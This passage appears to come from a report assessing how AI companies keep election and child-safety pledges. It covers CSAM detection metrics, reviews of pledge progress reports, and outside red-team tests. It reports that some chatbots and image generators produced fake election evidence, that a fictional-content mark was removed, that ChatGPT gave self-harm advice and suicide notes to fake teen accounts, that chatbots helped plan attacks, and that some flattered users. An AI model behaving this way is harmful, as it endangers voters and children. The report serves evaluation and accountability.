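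The share of abuse that a company misses is much harder to estimate. A company could run its classifier on every upload, including those that match a known hash, and publish the share of the known material that the classifier recognises. If Anthropic's classifier recognised 70 percent and did equally well on new material, its 2,018 classifier reports would imply that it had missed about 860 more. The true number would probably be higher, because classifiers tend to do better on pictures like those in their training data. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary uploads would not work well for CSAM, because if one upload in 100,000 were abusive, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none.

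A company could report how many of its investigations into influence operations began with its own detection and how many with an outside tip. Each outside tip about a campaign already using its model identifies a case its own systems had not yet caught. Staff could also run a harmless mock campaign through ordinary accounts and measure how long their colleagues took to notice it. The results might embarrass the company, and publishing the details could help real operators, but a figure such as the median time to detection would reveal little to them.

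### Models that nobody monitors

Anthropic scans for CSAM only on its own services, so finding out how often people misuse Claude would also require figures from the partners that offer it on other platforms.

There are no such figures for models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer cannot see what they do with them. An abusive picture made this way enters NCMEC's statistics only if someone finds and reports it, for instance after the offender uploads it to a social network that scans for CSAM. In that case, the report appears under the social network's name, and often nobody can tell which model made the picture. An influence operation can also write its articles with a downloaded model, and investigators would have to find it from what it publishes.

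This also makes a fall in a company's reports to NCMEC hard to interpret. Reports would go down if people stopped trying to abuse children with AI, but they would also go down if the company became very good at catching offenders, because some of them would move to open-weight models.

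## Outside reviews of companies' progress reports

Outside reviewers have examined several of the joint pledges by comparing what each company promised with what it later said it had done. The Brennan Center did this for the Munich accord, Thorn does it for the Safety by Design principles, and a group of academics did it for the 2023 White House commitments. All relied almost entirely on the companies' own accounts.

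### The Brennan Center's review of the Munich accord

The accord's 27 signatories had three chances to report their progress, according to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). In May 2024, Senator Warner wrote to ask what they were doing to carry out the accord. In September, the accord's website published updates from companies that chose to send them. In December, after the US election, the Brennan Center asked all 27 for more information.

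Warner got the most answers, with 85 percent of companies giving him at least some information. Fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, which probably helped, but he also wrote before the election, when companies had more reason to appear active.

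Companies that did respond often failed to address some of their commitments. On average, their responses covered 66.4 percent of the eight commitments, or a little over five. Replies to Warner covered slightly more, at 75 percent.

The reviewers then rated each company's response on each commitment. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), an appendix to the review, gives examples. The three below concern the promise to support public education.

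| Rating | What earned it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met, per self-report | Specific actions covering the full breadth of the commitment | Google told Warner about election information panels on several services, a €25 million investment and support for the Global Fact Check Fund |
| Partly met, per self-report | Some evidence, but too general or too narrow | Google's website update mentioned support for media literacy efforts |
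| Not met, or no information | No report, or a report that skipped the commitment | Anthropic's reply to Warner covered the other seven commitments but not this one |

The reviewers were stricter where the accord's wording was binding and more lenient where it only offered suggestions, with phrases such as "this might include". They marked a commitment as not applicable if a company's products had nothing to do with it. For example, they did not expect the chip designer Arm to have a policy on deceptive content.

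The final scores used each company's best rating on each commitment. Even so, many ratings were only partial. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not name any mechanism they used. Stability AI cited its membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group, but no work it had done there.

The reviewers assumed that every claim was true and did not look for outside evidence, so "met" means that a company described its work fully. "Not met" is even easier to misread, because 65.5 percent of those ratings went to companies that had not submitted a report, some of which may still have done useful work.

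Google's two ratings show how much a rating depended on the way a company described its work. Google presumably had one public education programme in 2024, but described it well in one document and thinly in the other. In the appendix, the Brennan Center faults the thin description for naming no specific action, but its quotation omits the part of Google's sentence in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* that names the Global Fact Check Fund. The lower rating is still defensible, since the update gave no amounts and did not mention the panels. The Brennan Center's two documents also disagree about whether the €25 million went to that fund or to media literacy programmes.

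Some of the claims on the accord's website would have been easy to check. GitHub said it had changed its acceptable use policies in April 2024 to cover tools for making disinformation, and anyone can compare the old and new versions. ElevenLabs said it was expanding the automated tools that stop users from cloning the voices of major candidates. A reviewer could have tested those tools by trying to clone candidates' voices.

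Other claims were true but hardly relevant. LG AI Research counted ChatEXAONE, a chatbot meant to make LG employees more productive, as progress under the accord because it cites its sources. Citing sources is useful, but it does little to counter faked recordings of candidates.

### Thorn's first annual report

Companies that adopted the Safety by Design principles also agreed to report their progress regularly. According to Portnoff in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended quarterly reports, but some companies would agree only to annual ones. Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke reported quarterly at first, and Thorn has since moved all the companies to annual reports.

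The first annual report, by Portnoff and Simpson, covers April 2024 to April 2025. Thorn let companies answer a survey about what they had done and what effect it had, sometimes followed by an interview, or point to transparency reports they had already published. Some did both. For Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI, the report only links to the companies' own documents, so a reader who wants to compare them with the others has to find the relevant passages and match them to the principles.

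Companies that answered the survey could also choose to let Thorn compare their answers with their promises and publish what was missing under the heading "Not Yet Implemented". Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral have such lists, but none of the six large American developers has one. As a result, some of the companies that look worst in the report are those that agreed to the most scrutiny.

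The sub-principle on provenance data shows the effect clearly. Metaphysic and OpenAI both use C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a record of origin to a file.

| Company | What it reported | Gap that Thorn listed |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | All images and videos generated on its site carry metadata about their origin | It had not checked and improved the system to withstand deliberate misuse |
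| Metaphysic | C2PA is on by default, and all its models have provenance built in | The same |
| OpenAI | All its "assets" carry C2PA metadata, and it has internal tools to help recognise its own images; work on adversarial settings continues | No gap analysis |

A figure of 100 percent means that every picture leaves the company with a label in its metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture. Metadata is easy to remove, so an offender can strip the label before passing the picture on. Thorn pointed this out to Civitai and Metaphysic. It may have had the same concern about OpenAI, or OpenAI's internal tools may have satisfied it, but readers can't tell which. Like OpenAI, Meta had no gap analysis, but it volunteered that people might be able to remove its invisible markers.

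Other impressive claims need the same care. Mistral reported that it had audited 100 percent of its datasets for CSAM and other exploitative material. A footnote explains that this refers to its filter for sexual content, and that exploitative pictures of children may contain no nudity. Invoke said it had found no abusive prompts that its monitoring had missed. But it had no system to detect abusive images its models generated, which would have been one of the best ways to find such prompts.

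Thorn stated that it had "not independently confirmed, investigated or audited" what companies told it. In October 2024, Civitai reported that it had stopped more than 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making AI-generated CSAM. The annual report, which counts from the day Civitai joined in April 2024, gives 380. Because a running total shouldn't fall, Civitai may have changed what it counted. An auditor would have asked Civitai to explain the difference.

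The earlier quarterly reviews, which Thorn (2025) summarised on a web page, have a big advantage over a single report because readers can use them to follow a gap over time. In July 2024 and again in January 2025, Thorn listed the lack of provenance data among Civitai's gaps. By April the company had added metadata, and only the narrower problem of misuse remained. In July 2024, Metaphysic needed to start systematic red teaming. It reported no further progress in October, when it was busy raising money, or in January, and the annual report still listed the gap.

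Thorn's general lessons from the first year included its warnings about pornography filters and open-weight models without lasting provenance data. It also found no meaningful protection against the misuse of AI agents and coding tools, which someone could use to build a "nudify" app or automate sexual extortion. Mistral's list of gaps included both kinds of tool and the lack of any measure to stop customers from retraining its models to produce abusive material.

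Thorn concluded overall that Safety by Design "is effective" when companies implement it rigorously. Its evidence was mostly large counts, such as hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and hundreds of removed models. If accurate, these counts are good evidence that companies acted, but they don't fully support Thorn's conclusion because they don't show how much abuse got through.

A second annual report, covering the year to April 2026, does not seem to have come out. The first appeared in October 2025, six months after the period it covered, so the second is late by that standard. Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026), published in August, describes new research and software but doesn't mention it. The year without a report includes most of the period in which Amazon sent NCMEC more than a million reports about its training data, and an outside reviewer could have asked useful questions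 about those reports.

According to the mid-year update, 86 companies use Thorn's products for detecting CSAM. OpenAI is a Thorn customer, and Mistral used to be. Thorn's expertise comes partly from this work, and nothing suggests that it reviewed any company leniently. But supplying software to companies it reviews makes Thorn less independent as a reviewer.

### Scores for the White House commitments

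Academic researchers have tried to compare companies more systematically. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in 2024. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, then looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed that the answer was yes.

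The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, with 83 percent, and Apple worst, with 13 percent.

Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question, and agreed on 75.6 percent of them before discussing the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so this is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the pledges' vague wording.

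None of the 30 questions is specifically about elections. One is about children, and it is based on two words, "protecting children", in a long sentence about research and privacy. The researchers ask what would count, since blocking CSAM and keeping young children away from a chatbot are quite different. They gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, and 11 of the 16 companies got it.

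The standard for earning a point was low. Anthropic earned its point by reporting CSAM to NCMEC, which US law already required. Meta earned one for working with Thorn and NCMEC, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. To treat all companies alike, the researchers credited good steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. That approach is consistent, but Meta's point for protecting children would mislead a parent who saw it.

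As with the Safety by Design duties, simple counting favours companies with narrow products. Companies that made no audio or images automatically got all four points for provenance data. Without those points, the chatbot developer Inflection would score 27 percent instead of 37 percent. The Brennan Center's "not applicable" rating is better because a promise that doesn't apply to a company doesn't count for or against it.

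Even an accurate score would not show whether the pledge changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Signing early probably did not cause much of that difference. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to what the White House wanted.

The researchers did, however, check companies' claims against what they had promised. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave no credit for that, because the promise was to share something beyond what was already public. Salesforce also got no point for its programme of rewards for people who report security flaws, because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. A careful reader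 can catch claims like these without access to a company's records.

The latest broad index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), was published in July and grades nine companies on 37 indicators, none specific to elections or children. Anthropic has the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all fail. These grades depend heavily on preparation for catastrophic risks, so Mistral's F is little evidence of how well it filters its training data for CSAM.

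The index draws on more kinds of evidence than the reviews of pledges do. Its seven expert graders see news investigations and the results of outside safety benchmarks, as well as company documents. A new indicator covers serious incidents, which could include harm to a child, and how companies responded to them. But the Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

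### Whether public scoring puts pressure on companies

All of these reviews mainly measure disclosure, so a company may raise its score as much by hiring a good writer as by building a good filter, even though the filter costs more. A company that publishes an honest list of its failures may also look worse than one that publishes nothing.

People who run such reviews know this, but argue that the alternative is usually no information at all. Thorn sees its progress reports as a source of public pressure, alongside its work on technical standards and legislation. The Brennan Center hopes that scrutiny from journalists, academics and the public will make breaking a promise more damaging to a company's reputation. Others can also test a published claim. For example, ElevenLabs has said publicly that it blocks clones of candidates' voices, so a journalist can try to make one and report the failure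 if it works.

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that scoring companies can help. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's (2024) study of the Ranking Digital Rights index, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on how well they respect users' rights. Kogen read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. This finding does not show that companies behaved better.

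The pressure on AI companies so far looks weak. More than half of the Munich signatories ignored the Brennan Center's request, although they had promised the public transparency. Only five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index answered its survey in 2026, and xAI, for the first time, did not. Civitai closed some of the gaps that Thorn had published, but Metaphysic mostly didn't. None of these companies faced a penalty beyond a poor rating that few customers will see.

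Reviewers have more material to assess where the law sets the standard. The 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026) examines changes to child safety and privacy on 70 platforms, including AI chatbots, in the context of British and EU law. Outsiders can often see a product change, such as a new default setting for children, without asking the company.

### Audits paid for from a common fund

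The Brennan Center's main proposal for any future election accord is independent audits of whether signatories have kept their promises. Signatories would fund the audits through a common pool, and a board of independent experts from universities and civil society would supervise the auditors.

If each company chose and paid its own auditor, an auditor who wanted to be hired again would have a reason to be lenient. With a common fund, a company that disliked its audit could not simply switch to another auditor. Under the White House accord of September 2026, however, the companies that signed are to hire their own auditors.

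An auditor with access to records could settle many of the questions the reviewers had to leave open. The auditor could trace Google's €25 million, ask X which detection systems its safety teams used, and find out what the companies that never replied had done. The auditor could also establish whether a safeguard existed before the company made its promise, which public documents are unlikely to reveal.

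But the auditor would need something more definite to check than a promise to "seek to" do something. The Brennan Center therefore also wants detailed guidance on what companies must report, and Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment state what evidence would count as keeping it. In child protection, Thorn is trying to supply that detail through technical standards. It led the creation of a working group at IEEE, an engineering organisation that sets such standards. In September 2025, the group voted to send a draft on child safety in generative AI to a ballot.

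The proposal doesn't say how much each company would pay, which records auditors could see, or whether they could publish findings over a company's objection. The last two matter most, because an auditor who saw only selected documents, or whose report stayed private, would add little to what the Brennan Center could do from the outside.

The fund would also be voluntary, which is a harder problem. A company that would not answer a questionnaire is unlikely to pay for an investigation of itself, and one that received a bad audit could leave. Companies might still join if they expected a law with stricter terms, or if governments or large customers refused to buy from companies that didn't join. The Brennan Center wants lawmakers to require transparency and enforce it, and does not regard audits as a replacement for legislation. The Munich accord's specific commitments have expired, so there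 is currently no accord for the fund to be part of.

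## Outside tests of released AI products on elections

Outside testers can enter requests into AI products that voters use and save the responses, without the company's records or cooperation. Some have tried to get these products to produce deceptive election material. Others have checked whether chatbots endorse false claims or give voters the right deadline. In 2026, chatbots were good at rejecting false claims but less reliable on voting rules, and image generators made convincing fakes.

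### Two tests from 2024

In early 2024, researchers gave 40 prompts about that year's US election to four image tools: Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. *Fake Image Factories* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024) reports that the tools produced election disinformation in 41 percent of cases overall, and in 59 percent of cases for prompts about voting itself. Midjourney had the highest overall rate, at 65 percent.

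The AI Democracy Projects, led by the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson, tested the information that AI models give voters. Election officials and AI researchers met at Columbia University and rated answers from five models, including GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama 2. They rated the answers for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness, according to Fast Company's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*. They judged about half the answers inaccurate and more than a third incomplete or harmful. In an Associated Press article carried by Fortune (2024), one of the officials, Seth Bluestein of Philadelphia, said chatbots were "not ready for primetime" on elections.

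Meta replied that such prompts did not reflect how people really use a chatbot. Companies could say the same about most later tests, but the objection is much stronger for tests of chatbot answers than for tests of image generators. A wrong answer to a question that no voter would ask does little harm. But someone who wants a forgery will try odd requests and needs only one to work, so an odd prompt is a fair test of an image generator.

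### How chatbots respond to false claims

The Brennan Center's study *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* tested AI products on both false claims and forgeries between February and August 2026. Lawrence Norden, one of its seven authors, explained the work in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

In the first part, the testers posed as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories. They drew on the profiles and posts of real election deniers and asked six chatbots about rigged voting machines, mass fraud, voting by noncitizens and similar claims. When a chatbot disagreed, they pressed it. All six declined to endorse any of the claims.

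Norden had expected worse, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. The chatbots flattered the testers, for example by praising their patriotism, but then told them that the facts contradicted their views. He pointed to research suggesting that this persuades suspicious people better than calling them fools.

The details were much less reliable than the conclusions. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error. Ahmed describes one case in which Claude correctly explained why a single bribed election worker could not rig an election, but added that ballots are only counted when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down, so the chatbots can hardly be blamed for those.

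A second test, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, had nearly the same result. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) put 50 leading questions about election controversies in ten states to six models, in English and Spanish. In English, the models refuted 91 percent of the false or misleading claims and affirmed 4 out of 300. They hedged in most of the remaining cases. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini hedged far more often than the other models.

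ISD probably got a slightly lower figure because some of the claims it tested were less familiar. Five of the six models failed to refute the claim in a question about "ballot harvesting" (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina, whereas all six did better on well-known fraud stories that journalists have debunked many times. Norden is somewhat reassured that new rumours usually repeat old themes. A chatbot can use existing information about how rarely ballots appear after the polls close, for example, but it still can't confirm whether one county's scanners broke down an hour ago.

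### Fakes from every image tool

In the second part of the study, the Brennan Center's team tried to make false evidence for the same conspiracy theories. They first asked the chatbots to write 100 prompts for image generators. Most refused, on the grounds that this would spread deceptive material, but xAI's Grok wrote them.

Norden thinks Grok's remark that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity came from the standing instructions xAI had published for it, which listed other prohibited subjects but not that one. In a more recent run, Grok no longer made the remark but still wrote the prompts. If Norden is right about the source, adding election disinformation to the list would not be enough to stop Grok from writing them.

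The team then got convincing fakes from every generation tool it tested. The fakes showed a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added government seals or real officials that the testers hadn't asked for, which made the fakes more convincing.

The same product could also behave differently depending on its speed setting. The slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark identifying it as fictional and would not remove the mark, but the faster version removed it.

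In October the team repeated its spring prompts on six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that two others had made convincing fakes easier to create and the rest had changed little.

| Product | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
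|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes produced realistic fakes; the faster version removed the warning from the memo | Produced cartoons in response to prompts about election fraud; the slower version refused to make the memo at all |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with no visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

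### Why two October tests of ChatGPT disagree

In the same month, NewsGuard found that OpenAI's new image generator produced false images about midterm candidates 80 percent of the time. This seems to contradict the Brennan Center, which had just singled out OpenAI for having improved.

The most likely explanation is that the Brennan Center and NewsGuard asked for pictures of different things. The Brennan Center's prompts were mainly about the voting process, such as ballots, drop boxes and official documents, while NewsGuard's were about candidates. OpenAI's new safeguard applies much more clearly to the voting process than to candidates. According to *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete* (Pearl, 2026), OpenAI said it would turn images into cartoons if they showed election interference or might discourage people from voting. A realistic picture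 that humiliates a candidate does neither, so ChatGPT could follow that rule perfectly and still do badly on NewsGuard's test.

Timing alone is a poor explanation for the difference between the two results. They came out about a week apart, and the later one was worse, even though OpenAI had announced its new safeguard on 20 October. A change of model is harder to rule out. If the Brennan Center's images came from an older generator than the one NewsGuard tested, the newer model could account for some of the difference. Running both sets of prompts on the same version on the same day would show whether it does.

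Pearl's own trial for Gizmodo suggests that the safeguard could also be bypassed on the subject it was designed for. He got ChatGPT to make a watermarked picture of someone destroying ballots, and thought OpenAI's "layer of friction" was not very thick. The Brennan Center had contacted all the major AI companies on the day it published its study, so OpenAI may also have become better at recognising prompts like those in the study than at recognising new ones.

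My reading of the promises changes little if the model did make a difference, because the two tests concern separate commitments.

The Brennan Center's retest is evidence that OpenAI made fake voting scenes harder to produce. NewsGuard's test is evidence against the effectiveness of the deepfake prevention that OpenAI listed among its safeguards in 2024. NewsGuard has an interest in finding problems because it sells AI companies services for keeping false claims out of their products, but its test did produce the images.

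### What a few dozen prompts can show

A small set of hand-written prompts can show that a product will make a certain kind of fake, but is much less reliable for measuring how often. If the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran each of its 40 prompts once on Midjourney, 65 percent means 26 images, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 50 to 78 percent. That range accounts only for chance variation, not for the choice of prompts, which a different author could have made easier or harder.

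Repeating the same prompts later, as the Brennan Center did, gets round part of this problem because the difficulty stays the same. But image generators are partly random, so a single prompt can mislead. Suppose Meta AI would make the fake executive order on half of all attempts. The chance that it refused once in April and complied once in October would then be

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

or one in four, with no change in the product at all. ChatGPT's switch to cartoons is better evidence of a real change, because it happened consistently across the fraud prompts and matched what OpenAI had announced.

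### Whether chatbots recognise AI-made images

The Brennan Center's team also showed its fakes to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated. Some invented a story behind the picture, or called it a photograph and credited it to a real person.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, should have made AI-generated images easier for chatbots to spot, because it required the images to carry digital labels. When the team repeated the test, the chatbots still did badly. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most of them did not check for the labels.

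Norden named Gemini as the exception. It read the metadata, which improved its performance, and its answers described what it had found without claiming certainty. That caution is right because an unlabeled picture may still be fake.

A developer whose chatbot misses a label is not necessarily in breach of the Act, since the developer can offer a separate detection tool. Norden thinks the larger weakness is that a company may use labels that other companies' tools can't read. A voter who doesn't know which company's generator made a suspicious picture may have to try several tools.

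Google opened a public detection site on 7 October. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) reports that the site recognises only images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean technology company. Novak also showed why a chatbot is a poor substitute for such a site. He used Gemini to make a picture of President Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini then identified Grimace as an addition but described the photograph of the two men as real.

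### What chatbots tell voters

Estimates of how many Americans ask chatbots about elections vary widely. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an October Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of voters said they had done so. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites another survey that puts the figure at two in five Americans. Even the lower estimate would mean eight million voters if 100 million people voted.

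The most reassuring results came from the States United Democracy Center, a nonpartisan organisation that supports state election officials. It collected nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI about voting in six states. *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that the rate of verifiable factual errors fell between late 2025 and early 2026, from 8.2 percent to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9 percent to zero for Google AI.

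An answer can be free of errors and still omit information that would help a voter. The States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in nearly 90 percent of its answers about races for governor. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4 percent of responses, and Google AI did so in 55.6 percent. The organisation works with the officials who run those websites, so it may value such referrals more than a voter who already has the right answer would.

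ISD judged completeness more strictly. Besides asking about false claims, it asked each model 150 ordinary questions in English about how to vote, and counted an answer as fully correct only if a voter could safely act on it. GPT-5.5's answers were fully correct 89 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 84 percent. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark scored between 61 and 66 percent.

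Many of the errors came from recent changes in the law. For example, five of the six models gave Arizona voters five business days after the election as the time limit for fixing a problem with their ballot signature. The limit for 2026 was five calendar days, so a voter who relied on the chatbot could have missed the deadline and lost their vote.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned the largest study from Dewey Digital, part of the consulting firm Dewey Square Group. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the study had collected 151,872 answers from seven products about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which partly answers Meta's old objection, although people may phrase questions differently to a chatbot.

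In a sample from October, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Because these rates come only from that sample, they are less precise than the study's total of 151,872 answers suggests.

Two other tests had higher figures. Schaul and Duncan's team at the Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county. The chatbots did not name the congressional district in 48 percent of the more than 3,000 guides. When they did name one, it was wrong 22 percent of the time, so roughly 41 percent of all guides had the right district and 11 percent had the wrong one. In an article, Wilkins calls the 48 percent an error rate, but it is the share of guides that left out the district.

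The company Forum AI asked four chatbots about news and politics. Almost 36 percent of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Account of the test | Products | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center | ChatGPT and Google AI, early 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
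| de la Fuente and colleagues | Six models, June 2026 | An outdated or inaccurate answer in English | 12% |
| Gardner | Seven products, October 2026 | An outdated or inaccurate fact about voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Six chatbots, October 2026 | The wrong district, in guides that named one | 22% |
| Bloomberg Government | Four chatbots, reported in May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |

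These rates measure different things. A question about the date of the general election is easier than one about which district a rural address belongs to, and a long answer has more room for a mistake than a short one. ISD chose states with recent changes in the law or a history of disputes, so its rate is probably higher than a national average would be. States United tested only two products and finished before some of the year's changes in election rules.

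The differences between products are more consistent. IFPG found errors or outdated information in a third of Claude's answers about voting, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. ISD also put ChatGPT's model well ahead of Claude's. In the Post's test, Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one address in five, whereas ChatGPT was rarely wrong, mostly because it rarely named a district. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings NPR reported, including IFPG's, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

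ISD's result for Claude also shows the limits of Anthropic's own test. Anthropic had found that Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95 percent of its questions about the midterms. With search available, the same model gave ISD a complete and correct answer only 64 percent of the time. The two sets of questions differed, but searching clearly did not ensure a correct answer. The Post traced some errors to voter-guide websites that were largely AI-generated. ChatGPT relied on a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", and as a result put one Georgia county in the wrong district.

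It is too early to say how much the companies' work with Democracy Works helped. ISD collected its answers in June and tested every model except Meta's through an API instead of the product voters see. OpenAI announced on 20 October that its integration was live, probably too late for some of the autumn tests. Anthropic told the Post that it was bringing official voting information into conversations on Claude.ai, which goes further than its earlier banner. The Post found serious errors despite these partnerships, but many were about candidates and districts, while the information OpenAI described was mainly about registration, deadlines and where to vote.

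### Worse answers in Spanish

Every model in ISD's study did worse on ordinary voting questions in Spanish than in English. The share of complete and correct answers fell from 71 percent in English to 55 percent in Spanish. GPT-5.5's share fell by only 7 percentage points, while Muse Spark's fell by 23, from 61 to 38 percent. Most of the decline came from omissions, even though the Spanish answers were no shorter than the English ones. For example, a Spanish speaker might learn that voting by mail was possible without learning the deadline.

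In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, IFPG found that 32 percent of its voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. A refusal is safer than a wrong deadline, but it leaves Spanish speakers with less help. Only 15 percent of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had promised equal accuracy in every language, though OpenAI said its Democracy Works integration would work "across languages". Anthropic's published election scores from April don't separate English from Spanish, so the average could be high despite a gap like the one ISD found.

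### Recommending candidates

In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were also recommending candidates. When NPR pressed five of them, four listed people to vote for.

A chatbot could produce such a list without bias by asking what a voter cares about and matching the answers to the candidates' positions, as some voter guides do. But naming a candidate for someone who has given no preferences is hard to reconcile with a promise of even-handedness, such as Anthropic's. A chatbot with wrong information about who is running could even recommend someone who isn't on the ballot.

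### How companies responded

Some companies acted on what the testers found. Amazon identified the cause of the errors the Post found and stopped Alexa from making voter guides. OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT handled such requests after the Post contacted it. These changes came in the last days of the campaign, after some states had begun early voting. People who had already received an inaccurate guide would not have known it was wrong.

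## Outside tests of AI products on child safety

To test how chatbots treat children, adult researchers at outside groups register accounts with a false age, hold conversations that a troubled teenager might have, and grade the replies. Companies also test each other's chatbots this way. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports that Meta's contractors used fake teenage accounts on rival chatbots. Sexual images of children are much harder to test for, so outside evidence on them comes mostly from inspecting training data and counting the material found online.

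### Three invented 13-year-olds

According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds in July 2025. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one was curious about alcohol and drugs. The researchers entered 20 prepared prompts from each account, in conversations of up to two hours. They called a reply harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, and ChatGPT's replies to 45 of the 60 prompts met that definition. It gave the depressed girl advice about self-harm within two minutes and later wrote suicide notes for her.

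The study's headline figure, that 53 percent of ChatGPT's responses were harmful, comes from a separate test that used no teenage accounts. The researchers sent the same 60 prompts to the model through its API, 20 times each, and judged 638 of the 1,200 replies harmful. The harmful replies all came from 36 of the prompts, and about 89 percent of the replies to those prompts were harmful.

The 53 percent figure therefore depends heavily on how many prompts of each sort the researchers happened to write. But the pattern also reflects badly on OpenAI, because the model must have given a harmful answer nearly every time to most of those 36 prompts.

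ChatGPT failed on more of the prompts than the model did through the API. The Center suspects that hidden instructions in the product made the model more compliant. The longer conversations could also explain the difference, since the researchers tried again when ChatGPT refused, as a determined teenager would.

The grading rule was broad: it counted replies as failures even if they came with a warning, and some of the prompts asked for facts that a health website might also give. A narrower rule might have counted fewer failures, but any reasonable rule would have counted the suicide notes. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and reported, in a story carried by Global News, that ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour but then gave detailed plans for it. OpenAI replied that it was still refining how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations.

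The Center later worked with CNN to test how ten chatbots responded to requests about violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the test used accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. Eight of the chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. A 13-year-old who gives their real age can't open a Claude account, so Claude's result probably reflects how it treats violent requests from anyone, not protections for children. Character.AI encouraged attacks, according to the Center's summary in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*.

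### One harmful message every few minutes

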